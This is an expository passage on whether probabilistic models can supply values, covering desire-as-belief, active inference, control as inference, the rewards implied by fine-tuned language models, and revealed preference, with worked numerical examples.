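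Bradley and List accept that facts and values may sometimes be correlated, and say that Invariance is implausible when they are. If learning that the operation will go ahead gives the doctor evidence that it would be bad, it is no surprise that the doctor wants it less.

In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) argue that Invariance contradicts the decision theory Lewis used. On the usual reading of Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome news would be, and something already certain is not news, so its desirability is zero. Suppose recovery is 20 units better than continued illness. If the chance of recovery is 50%, news of recovery is worth +10 and news of continued illness is worth −10. If the chance is 99%, they are worth +0.2 and −19.8. Once recovery is certain, news of it is worth nothing. The desirability of recovery therefore changes when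 we learn of it, so the first step of Lewis's proof fails.

It is unclear how much this helps the thesis. Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey himself assumed Invariance, as did the decision theorist James Joyce. In the recovery example, the difference stays at 20 units and only the zero point moves. If we keep the zero fixed, as Williams does, Invariance holds and the contradiction returns.

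If we let the zero move, everything we are certain of has the same desirability, so the thesis oddly requires us to be equally confident that each such thing is good. A doctor who learned that a patient had recovered would have to be as confident that the recovery was good as she would have been that the death was good if she had learned that the patient had died. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the measurement of desirability changes, not the ranking of outcomes. This seems fair as an account of desire, since people do stop wanting what they already have, but a probability that changes in this way doesn't look like an estimate of a fact about goodness.

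Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest escaping the proof by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. Williams shows that a similar contradiction arises under two common formulations of causal decision theory. A third avoids it, but he finds that formulation objectionable for other reasons.

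### How good, and how likely to be good

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Lewis's proof, but they have their own argument against the simple thesis that desirability is the probability of being good. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and may drown. We are, say, 95% certain that it would be good for Ann to survive, and just as certain about Bob. We also think it about twice as desirable for both to survive as for one. On the simple thesis, the probability that it would be good for both to survive must then be about 190%, which is impossible. With six friends in the water, the same reasoning means we could be at most one-sixth confident that it would be good to save a particular one.

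If both friends drowning counts as zero, "twice as desirable" means that we would be indifferent between one friend surviving for certain and a coin toss that decides whether both survive or neither does. That attitude is not irrational. The mistake is to use our confidence that something is good as a measure of *how* good it is.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this mistake by allowing goodness to come in degrees. On this view, a rational person desires *A* to the extent of its expected goodness:

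$$V(A) = \sum_g g \times P(\text{the world is good to degree } g \mid A)$$

Suppose a lifeboat crew can head for Ann alone, with a 90% chance of saving her, or try to reach both friends, with a 50% chance of saving both and a 50% chance of saving neither. If each life saved counts as 10, the expected goodness is 9 for heading for Ann and 10 for trying to reach both. A crew that wanted only to maximise the probability of a good outcome would head for Ann, but on Broome's view it should try to reach both.

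Broome's thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula once we label each possible world with its degree of goodness, and Lewis's proof doesn't refute it. Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves a result against the thesis in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, but the proof requires three further conditions.

Broome's thesis is probably the most promising way to derive the loss from the model. If a model contained probabilities for each degree of goodness, we could calculate every action's expected goodness and choose the action with the highest. But this is the expected utility formula with "goodness" in place of "utility". Broome thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept the formula, because it leaves open what makes one world better than another. Humeans think people's desires ultimately determine which worlds are better, and anti-Humeans disagree.

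Estimating degrees of value also requires evidence about them. A biopsy can show whether a forecast of cancer was right, but no test shows that a patient's life was good to degree 7. A model trained on people's ratings learns to predict how people rate lives, which may differ from how good those lives are.

### Goodness that depends on who is judging

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes "the operation would be good" expresses the same proposition whatever a person believes and wants. If the proposition can change with the person's beliefs and desires, the proof fails. After the colleague's remark, for example, the sentence might express a different proposition, with a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3, and belief would match desire again.

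Lewis had anticipated this and called it "too easy". As long as the probabilities cover the right range of values, we can always find *some* proposition whose probability equals the strength of a desire. But we would have no reason to call it the proposition that the thing desired is good.

Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of ethics do make "good" or "right" depend on the speaker or agent. According to one form of subjectivism, for instance, "this is good" means "I approve of this". The familiar objection is that if Mary calls an operation good and John says it isn't, each merely reports an attitude, so they don't disagree about anything. Hájek and Pettit think the two can still argue usefully if they assume their minds work alike, since a difference in attitude would then suggest one of them has made a mistake.

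This loophole preserves the link between belief and desire, but it makes a belief about goodness partly a belief about oneself. Even if a model correctly estimated what a doctor and a poisoner each approve of, someone would still have to decide whose approval to act on.

A more plausible case is the word "right". Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results given the agent's own probabilities. The right act could then differ between two doctors who have different evidence about a patient, even if the standard for a good outcome is the same for everyone. This version doesn't make goodness depend on anyone's approval, but it needs a standard of goodness before anyone can work out which act is right.

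An earlier version of Bradley and Stefánsson's paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), argues that if desirability measures news value, Broome's degrees of goodness must also shift with a person's desires. Hájek and Pettit themselves suggest that Lewis's results may support what they take to be the core of Hume's view, that desires are distinct from beliefs about features of the world that don't depend on desire.

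### Does believing that something is good move anyone?

Even if a model has accurate beliefs about value, those beliefs may not affect what the system does. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* separately considers whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and whether they would be motivated to pursue it.

In Hájek and Pettit's summary, some motivational internalists hold that nobody can believe that something is good without wanting it, while others make this claim only about rational people, or people who fully understand what they believe. Externalists hold that the belief moves someone only with the help of a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

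The Humean theory of motivation is that we are, in Lewis's words, "moved entirely by desire". Lewis considers a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is an old friend of yours, friendly and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe appointing Meane would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean would say that your belief overcame your desires. Lewis replies that desires can be warm, like your wish to have Neiss as a colleague, or cold, like your wish to hire the best candidate, and that a cold desire moved you.

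This reply makes the Humean theory hard to test. *Doing What Is Best* notes that Lewis uses "desire" for every state that moves us, so whatever made you vote for Meane counts as a desire. An anti-Humean can accept that usage and say that some desires are beliefs about what is good, which is the position Lewis's proof was meant to refute.

Internalism about rational people also tells us little about what a particular system will do, because the system may not be rational in that sense. Bradley and Stefánsson make a similar point about the desire-as-belief thesis, which they interpret as a requirement of rationality. People often want things they know won't satisfy them. Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, allows that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, but such a requirement doesn't itself produce the desires.

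Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their direction of fit. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Both lists might include butter. If the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, whereas the detective has made a mistake in his list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, which should fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's list, which the world should be made to fit.

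A model's probability that an operation would be good has the same direction of fit as the detective's list. The probability should change with the evidence, but a high probability doesn't make anyone operate. An engineer could write a program that always performs the act with the highest expected goodness, so that the same figure would respond to evidence and guide behaviour. But the engineer could just as easily make the program choose the act with the lowest expected goodness, without changing any belief about value.

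The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises this separation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A highly intelligent system could therefore aim to cure patients or to poison them.

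Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on the Humean theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. A system might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. To refute the thesis on moral grounds, a critic would have to show that there are moral facts, that every sufficiently intelligent system would come to believe them, and that these beliefs would outweigh its other motivations. The last claim seems especially hard to establish for every possible system. But the thesis is about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals a system trained in a particular way is likely to have.

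### Comparing what is at stake across moral theories

People who want to act on their moral beliefs are often unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (Future of Life Institute, 2018) presents this as a problem for AI alignment too, since the people who build AI systems have the same doubts. A natural proposal is to give each theory a probability and choose the act with the highest expected value across theories.

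Take the patient who refuses an operation that would add two years of good health. Suppose the surgeon gives a probability of 80% to a theory on which only years of good health count, and 20% to a theory on which operating without consent is seriously wrong. On the first theory, operating is better than respecting the refusal by 2 units. On the second, it is worse by *k* units. The expected value of operating, compared with respecting the refusal, is

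$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times k$$

which is positive if *k* is less than 8 and negative if it is more. The probabilities don't determine *k*. Nor does the second theory, if it only tells us how serious wrongs compare with one another. As with each traveller's utilities, we could multiply all its numbers by ten without changing any of its recommendations. Broome's formula assumes that somebody has already solved this problem, because it puts every possible world on a single scale of goodness.

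The surgeon could avoid the comparison by following the most probable theory, but the answer would then depend on how we count theories. If a theory about health had a probability of 60% and a theory about rights had 40%, the surgeon would follow the theory about health. But if we split the theory about health into two versions with 30% each, the surgeon would follow the theory about rights.

Another approach is to put every theory on a scale from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. With only two options, operating scores 0.8 and respecting the refusal scores 0.2, so the surgeon should operate. Now add a third option, giving the patient a fatal dose of a drug, which would cost 20 years of good health. On the theory about health, respecting the refusal is now 20/22 of the way from the worst option to the best, or about 0.91. Suppose that, on the theory about rights, the fatal dose is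 exactly as wrong as the operation. The scores are then:

| Option | Theory about health (80%) | Theory about rights (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Respect the refusal | 0.91 | 1 | **0.93** |
| Give a fatal dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The surgeon should now respect the refusal, but only because of an option that both theories rank last or joint last. There are other ways to set the scales, and each involves a judgement about how much a theory's concerns should count. We could assign probabilities to these methods too, but we would then need a rule for combining their recommendations.

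### Reward as evidence about one's own values

A more modest proposal is that people can estimate their own values. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, note that people often say things like "I thought I wanted this, but then I tried it and it was pretty dull". Such remarks express beliefs about one's own values, and experience can correct those beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence comes from reward, the brain signals that make experiences feel good or bad.

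In their example, someone tries a Mexican dish called escamoles, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Learning that it is made of ant larvae disgusts them, which counts as evidence against that conclusion. Learning that it is healthy raises its estimated value again, without any new reward, because they already believe that health is valuable. They then reflect that people feel disgust at insects automatically, which makes the disgust weaker evidence about their values, so they partly reverse the earlier downgrade. Statisticians call this explaining away. Similarly, a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain once we know that somebody has been watering the garden.

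To update in this way, a person needs to know how likely each reward would be under different values. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that they value a dish, and thinks they would enjoy it with a probability of 80% if they did and 30% if they didn't. Enjoying it raises the probability that they value it to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx 0.73$$

An ascetic who regards pleasure as a sign of temptation might swap the 80% and the 30%, and the same enjoyment would then lower the probability to 27%. The pleasure itself doesn't show which of them is right. Both need an assumption that connects rewards to values.

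Wentworth and Lorell defend their assumption in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). Harry Potter doesn't exist, but we can still learn about him, because the books and films consistently depict the same boy. Likewise, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly accounts for many of their reward signals. A drug rush doesn't fit the pattern, so we should treat it as a fault in the signal, as we would if a television screen suddenly turned blue. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that human rewards might not fit any such pattern, in which case the sceptic about values would be right.

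Commenters on the post question whether the pattern is enough to determine what someone values. One points out that some drug users say they love the drug and plan to take it again, and don't regard this as a fault in their reward system. Another mentions rats that dislike very salty food but start to like it when they lack salt. We could say that the rats' values have changed, or that they valued a healthy balance of salt all along. The reply is to prefer the more compact description. That rule is reasonable for describing a rat, but someone deciding whether to give up a drug may not care which account of their past rewards is more compact.

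If "values" means the most compact explanation of a person's rewards, estimating them is an ordinary scientific problem, and the result describes that person. If "values" means what the person has reason to pursue, treating rewards as evidence of values is a normative assumption that observation alone can't supply. Someone whose brain rewarded cruelty would learn from those rewards that they valued cruelty in the first sense, but would need a further argument to conclude that they had any reason to be cruel. Wentworth draws a related distinction in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), which argues that we can't define goodness as whatever humans value.

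## What happens when goals are written as probabilities?

Some neuroscientists and engineers write an agent's goal as a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. Goals then have the same mathematical form as beliefs, so a probabilistic model might appear to supply both.

The translation is easy. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and a utility function *u* gives each of them a finite number. Define

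$$g(x) = \frac{e^{u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{u(x')}$$

The values of *g* are positive and add up to 1, so *g* is a probability distribution. Taking logarithms gives log *g*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) − log *Z*. Since log *Z* is the same for every outcome, an agent that maximises expected log *g* makes the same choices as one that maximises expected utility. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that writing preferences in this form loses nothing. A distribution that encodes an agent's goals is called a preference distribution.

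Now suppose a patient has a 10% chance of recovering without treatment and a 60% chance with it. The patient wants to recover, with a utility for recovery that is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than the utility for staying ill:

| | Stays ill | Recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without treatment | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected with treatment | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Preference distribution | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A trial showing that the treatment works less well than doctors thought would change the second row but give the patient no reason to change the third. The 0.9 in the third row isn't the probability of any event, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of units for utility. Doubling every utility changes none of the patient's choices between gambles, but it raises the 0.9 to 81/82, or about 0.99.

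The patient can compare the options by their expected surprise, which is another name for the expected log score. Measured against the preference distribution, expected surprise is 2.08 without treatment and 0.98 with it, so the patient should accept treatment. If we measured surprise against the patient's own forecasts instead, the figures would be 0.33 and 0.67, and the patient should refuse treatment because staying ill is more predictable. Critics call this the dark room problem, because an agent that wanted only to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

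### Active inference

The best-known use of preference distributions is active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Researchers use it to describe brains and to design artificial agents. The agent has a predictive model of how hidden states of the world produce observations and how its actions change those states. As observations arrive, it updates its beliefs about the hidden states, usually by an approximation to Bayes' theorem. It then scores each policy by its expected free energy, where lower is better. Levine writes this as

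$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] \;-\; \sum_t I_{\pi}(z_t; x_t)$$

where *x* is an observation, *z* is a hidden state and *t* is the time step. The first term is expected surprise measured against the preference distribution, and it makes the agent seek its goal. In Levine's example, the preference distribution gives nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C, so getting cold is surprising and the creature reaches for a coat. The second term is how much the agent expects each observation to tell it about the hidden state, and it makes the agent seek information.

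An agent that only maximises expected utility values a medical test if the result might improve a later decision. An active inference agent also values the information directly. The earlier test for our patient's disease provides, on average, 0.053 units of information about whether the patient is ill. If the discomfort of the test lowers expected log *g* by 0.08, and nothing else distinguishes having the test from skipping it, the agent should skip it. If we halve all the utilities, the discomfort lowers expected log *g* by only 0.04, and the agent should have the test. Halving the utilities would not change any decision in ordinary decision theory, but here it changes how much discomfort the agent will accept to learn something. Whoever sets the preference distribution therefore also decides how much discomfort is acceptable.

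In many simulations, the designer sets the prior belief. *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, for example, describes a model that converts the return from each outcome into a prior belief with the same kind of exponential formula as above. For animals, the theory appeals to evolution. As Gershman (2019) explains in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, it assumes that our ancestors were less likely to reproduce if they spent a lot of time in bad states, so we have inherited the belief that such states are improbable. This might explain why people want sugar, but it doesn't show that they should eat it.

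Agents can also learn their preferences from past experience or expert demonstrations, as *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes. But someone has to decide that these are good guides. For example, a patient who has been ill for ten years has a lot of experience of illness but doesn't want to stay ill. Learning from an expert's choices also requires an assumption about how those choices reflect what the expert wants.

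### Four ways to specify one goal

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much the form of the preference distribution matters. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves, without knowing in advance where each action would take them. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one tile, while "soft" preferences spread it over several, with more on tiles closer to the target. Some agents also had a separate preference distribution for each time step, which gave them intermediate goals. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes:

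| Preferences | Intermediate goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft | Yes | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the main learning phase |
| Hard | No | Slower still, with a drop in success around episode 50 and a quick recovery |
| Soft | No | A sharper drop, but slightly more success overall than with hard preferences |

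The agents with intermediate goals did best, but they learned one route and kept to it. Those without intermediate goals found all six routes to the corner and learned more about the grid, which might help them if something blocked a route.

The agents without intermediate goals also sometimes rated routes that missed the corner above routes that reached it. This can happen in a simplified example where the preference distribution gives the corner 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. Each route's score is its expected surprise minus the information the agent expects to gain, and lower scores are better. If the agent knows a route to the corner, it expects three steps on other tiles, with a surprise of 4.6 each, and one step on the corner, with a surprise of 0.1, for a total score of 13.9. If it has no information about where an unfamiliar route leads, it expects a surprise of 4.1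 and an information gain of 2.2 units at each step, for a score of 1.9 per step and 7.6 in total. The agent therefore rates the unfamiliar route higher, even if that route misses the corner.

All four kinds of agent had the same final target, but the designers' choices affected how the agents pursued it. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function, which engineers use in reinforcement learning to assign utility to individual steps of behaviour.

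### Preferences that don't fit the model

The agents in the grid could see where they were. When observations only partly reveal the hidden state, a designer may not be free to choose any preference distribution. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) distinguish a forecast distribution, which predicts states and observations, from a target distribution, which encodes the preferred ones. Some derivations in active inference assume that both distributions connect states to observations in the same way. Champion and colleagues prove that this assumption rules out some preferences.

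Their example has two states and two observations, which we can think of as a patient who is well or ill and a crude test that reads "clear" or "not clear". The test reads "clear" for 60% of well patients and 40% of ill ones. Suppose an agent aims at an 80% chance of a clear reading. If *s* is the target probability that the patient is well, then

$$0.6\,s + 0.4\,(1-s) = 0.8$$

and *s* = 2. The target would have to give the patient a 200% chance of being well and a −100% chance of being ill. Even a patient who is certainly well gets a clear reading only 60% of the time, so the only targets that fit the model are between 40% and 60%.

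The problem arises when a designer needs preferences over states and observations at once. Champion and colleagues note that agents with preferences over only one can work well. The restriction also doesn't select a goal, because any target distribution over "well" and "ill" fits the model, including one in which the patient is certain to be ill.

### One currency or a new label?

Some defenders of active inference think it removes the distinction between wanting and believing. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) quotes a claim that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will not be hungry. The brain can reduce the mismatch between a prediction and the world by changing either one. In *Beyond desire?*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues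 that desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs". The view is attractive because one set of principles might cover perception, movement and planning, and because agents explore without a separate bonus for curiosity.

*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) collects several replies to the question of why the rat doesn't just revise its prediction and accept that it will be hungry. One is that animals have innate "first priors", predictions of the bodily states they need to stay alive. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) also takes this view and argues that the brain gives such predictions priority. Another reply is that the strength of a desire corresponds to its precision, the weight the brain gives a prediction relative to incoming evidence.

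Yon and colleagues object that extra weight on a prediction means less weight on the evidence against it. Someone reaching for a mug needs to represent both that their hand is not there yet and that they want it to be. A single prediction that the hand is on the mug can't represent both. If that prediction were strong enough to override the senses, the person would lose track of their hand. But people correct a reach partway through when something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also mention people with addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

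Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reply that active inference models of decision-making do contain terms for what an agent desires and how strongly. This is a good answer to the objection that the theory has no room for desire, but it undermines the stronger claim that desires and predictions are the same, because the models represent them separately.

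Gershman argues that the approach is a "notational variant" of Bayesian decision theory if log probabilities match utilities. In ordinary forecasts, they often don't. Someone born into poverty, for example, may correctly expect to go without basic goods they want. Some defenders accept much of this. In *Active inference* (2019), Noor Sajid, Philip Ball and Karl Friston say that we can interpret a reward function as a log prior preference, or the other way round. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) says that one approach needs someone to determine a utility function and the other needs a reference function that includes the desired distribution.

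Whether brains store goals and predictions in similar ways is an empirical question, and using the same notation for both may help researchers study it. But the critics seem right that the notation doesn't supply the goal. In the patient's table, the first two rows don't determine the third, so somebody still has to fill it in.

### Control as inference

Another method, control as inference, puts the utility in a likelihood. Engineers invent an event, "optimality", and stipulate that behaviour with a higher reward makes it more likely. If *τ* is a course of action and its results, and all rewards *r* are zero or below, they can set the probability of optimality to $e^{r(\tau)}$. Bayes' theorem then gives

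$$p(\tau \mid \text{optimal}) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)}$$

When goals are written as probabilities, choosing what to do looks like inferring what probably happened, assuming that what happened was optimal. Engineers can then use the same software for planning as for ordinary statistics.

The doctor's expected losses of 6 for treating and 10 for waiting become rewards of −6 and −10. If the two options are equally likely beforehand, conditioning on optimality gives treatment a probability of 98%. Dividing all the losses by four would lower that probability to 73%, although the doctor's preferences between gambles would stay the same. If a poisoner swapped the two original rewards, the probability of treatment would be 2%.

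Bayes' theorem holds in each case, but nobody has observed the optimality event. Checking how often treatment is "optimal" would require first deciding what counts as a good result.

Conditioning on a goal can also give bad advice. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, imagine two people who want to meet but can't contact each other. There are two bars, and each person normally goes to the first with a probability of 55%. If Alice conditions on meeting Bob, her probability of going to the first bar becomes

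$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.55}{0.55 \times 0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.45} \approx 0.60$$

But if meeting Bob is all she cares about, she should always go to the first bar. That would give her a 55% chance of meeting him, compared with 51% if she follows the formula. The formula mistakenly treats the meeting she hopes for as something she has already observed.

Tolpin and Dobkin prefer to specify preferences directly as probabilities rather than through rewards. Alice may like a loud bar on some evenings and a quiet one on others, so going to one of them 55% of the time may reflect her preferences rather than a failed attempt to choose the better bar. This is a reasonable way to describe a taste for variety, but the 55% has to come from Alice. In their example, we learn it by observing her or from an oracle.

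### The reward implied by a fine-tuned model

When developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fine-tune a base model, which they have already trained to predict text. They usually reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, which is often the one it started as. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

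where *y* is an answer and *β* determines the size of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π is from π<sub>ref</sub>. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Rearranging this formula gives *r* = *β* log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + *β* log *Z*. With this substituted for *r*, the objective equals *β* log *Z* minus *β* times the KL divergence of π from π\*, so it is largest when π = π\*.

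The rearranged formula also works for policies that nobody trained with a reward. Take any policy that gives some probability to exactly the same answers as the reference. It is the best policy for the reward

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimisation, another fine-tuning method, has the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". In this sense the subtitle is true, but the implied reward depends on the reference. Suppose a model gives two answers, *A* and *B*, with equal probability:

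| Reference probabilities | Implied reward for *B* minus implied reward for *A* |
|---|---|
| *A* 50%, *B* 50% | 0 |
| *A* 90%, *B* 10% | *β* log 9 ≈ 2.2*β* |
| *A* 10%, *B* 90% | −*β* log 9 ≈ −2.2*β* |

The same model therefore appears to encode a preference for *A*, for *B* or for neither, depending on the reference we compare it with. Even when we know the reference, the model's probabilities don't determine *β*, because doubling both *β* and the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

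The formula can also give a "reward" where there is only evidence. When our patient tested positive, the probability of disease rose from 4% to 20%. If we treat the 4% as the reference and the 20% as the policy, with *β* = 1, the implied reward is log 6 higher for "ill" than for "healthy". The doctor didn't want the patient to be ill; the 6 arises because a positive result is six times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one.

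Wishful thinking can have the same form. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models agents that weigh preferences about their own beliefs against the cost of changing their minds. In a simple version, a patient who starts from the 20% and has a preference of log 6 for believing "healthy" ends up back at 4%. Someone who never took the test would also estimate 4%, so you can't tell from the number alone that a wish produced it.

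If we know how a developer trained a model, we may be able to tell which reference and which reward to use. But we can't tell from the formula whether the finished model pursues that reward.

### Do fine-tuned models predict people worse?

If fine-tuning multiplies a forecast by a reward, the result may no longer be a good forecast. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that a player in a game will retaliate and a 40% chance that they will cooperate. If the reward multiplies the odds of cooperation by four, the probability of retaliation falls to about 27%, although nobody has learned anything new about the player.

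Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, looked for this effect in 120 pairs of open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Each pair consisted of a base model and an "aligned" version that the same developer had fine-tuned. They gave the models the history of a game up to the point where a person had to choose, and read off the probability that each model assigned to each choice. They then measured how closely these probabilities correlated with what people did in 10,050 decisions. After they excluded pairs that gave unreliable or very poor predictions in a particular type of game, the better model was:

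| Games lasting several rounds | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| Total | **213** | **22** |

Prompt format doesn't explain the gap. When both models in a pair received the same plain text, the base models still won five times as often as the aligned ones.

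The result reversed when there was no history to take into account. In 2,416 one-shot textbook games, the aligned model predicted people better in 57 pairs and the base model in 14. For choices between simple lotteries, the aligned models did better by 62 to 28. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining, trust and negotiation games, then fell behind from the second round onwards. Fine-tuning therefore probably did not make the models worse at everything.

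Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment pushes models towards behaviour that people approve of and away from bluffing and retaliation, which become more important as a game goes on. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. For one-shot games, they also based their measure of "normative" behaviour on the Nash equilibrium rather than on approval. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the aligned models' predictions were closer to it. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both suspects to confess, which isn't the cooperative behaviour that raters supposedly reward. The aligned models may instead have learned textbook answers.

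The people in the longer games were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, so the results might differ for games between people. But anyone who uses a chatbot to forecast how customers will haggle should compare its predictions with real customers' behaviour and, if available, with the base model's predictions.

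## Can preferences be recovered from choices?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If it worked for every agent, nobody would have to specify an agent's goal as a utility function or a preference distribution. But a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A doctor who treats a patient may think the disease is likely, or may think it unlikely but consider a missed case very bad. Someone who sees only the decision has to work out how much the doctor's beliefs and preferences each contributed.

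### Savage's theorem and state-dependent utility

Representation theorems describe when this is possible for an agent with coherent preferences. The best-known one, published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, concerns preferences between acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every state. If the preferences meet certain conditions, including completeness and transitivity, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

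Savage derives probabilities from bets. Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that Savage counts two events as equally probable if the agent doesn't mind which of them a prize depends on. Suppose a patient is indifferent between winning $100 if she is ill and winning $100 if she is healthy. On Savage's test, she thinks she has a 50% chance of being ill. But money may be worth more to her when she is ill, because she will have to pay for treatment. If the $100 is worth four times as much to her then, her indifference means that she gives illness a probability of only 20%, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If every sum of money is worth four times as much to her when she is ill, her bets will meet all of Savage's conditions, so no further bet will reveal the mistake.

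The same thing can happen with any state. Multiply the state's probability by a number *k*, divide all the utilities in that state by *k*, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here is the result for the doctor's original losses, with *k* = 4 for the disease:

| | Disease | No disease | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original probabilities** | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Treat | 10 | 5 | 6 |
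| Wait | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| **New probabilities** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Treat | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Wait | 12.5 | 0 | 6.25 |

Both expected losses are now divided by 1.6, and any other option's would be too, so the doctor's choices don't change. In 1987, the statistician Herman Rubin drew the general conclusion that choices alone can't separate utility from the prior.

Savage's theorem gives a unique answer because it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, note that this makes the standard theorems unlikely to describe real people correctly. Defending Savage by treating "$100 while ill" and "$100 while healthy" as different outcomes creates another problem. His theory allows any outcome to be paired with any state, so a patient would need preferences about an act that gives her "$100 while ill" when she is healthy.

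### Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, axiomatized by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, avoids such impossible acts. It uses only the agent's preferences about which propositions are true, given the agent's actual beliefs about how the world works. As in Lewis's proof, the desirability *V* of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true. Broome regards this as a good theory of what is valuable, though perhaps not of what to do. But preferences between propositions contain less information than preferences between Savage's acts, and usually don't determine the probabilities.

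Suppose someone is about to bet on a fair coin. Winning and losing each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of +1 and −1, so "I will either win or lose", which is certain, has a desirability of 0. Broome gives the rule for redescribing such preferences. Up to a change of unit, the new probabilities and desirabilities are

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\bigl(1 + c\,V(A)\bigr), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{V(A)}{1 + c\,V(A)}$$

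where *c* is any number that keeps every probability positive. With *c* = 0.5, the result is:

| | Probability | Desirability | Probability × desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, original | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Lose, original | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Win, redescribed | 0.75 | +2/3 | +0.5 |
| Lose, redescribed | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

On the new description, the person thinks they have a three-in-four chance of winning but minds losing three times as much as they enjoy winning. Bolker's axioms require that we can always divide propositions further, for example into "I win and it rains" and "I win and it stays dry". The rule also applies to these narrower propositions, and every proposition keeps its place in the ranking because *V*′ increases whenever *V* does.

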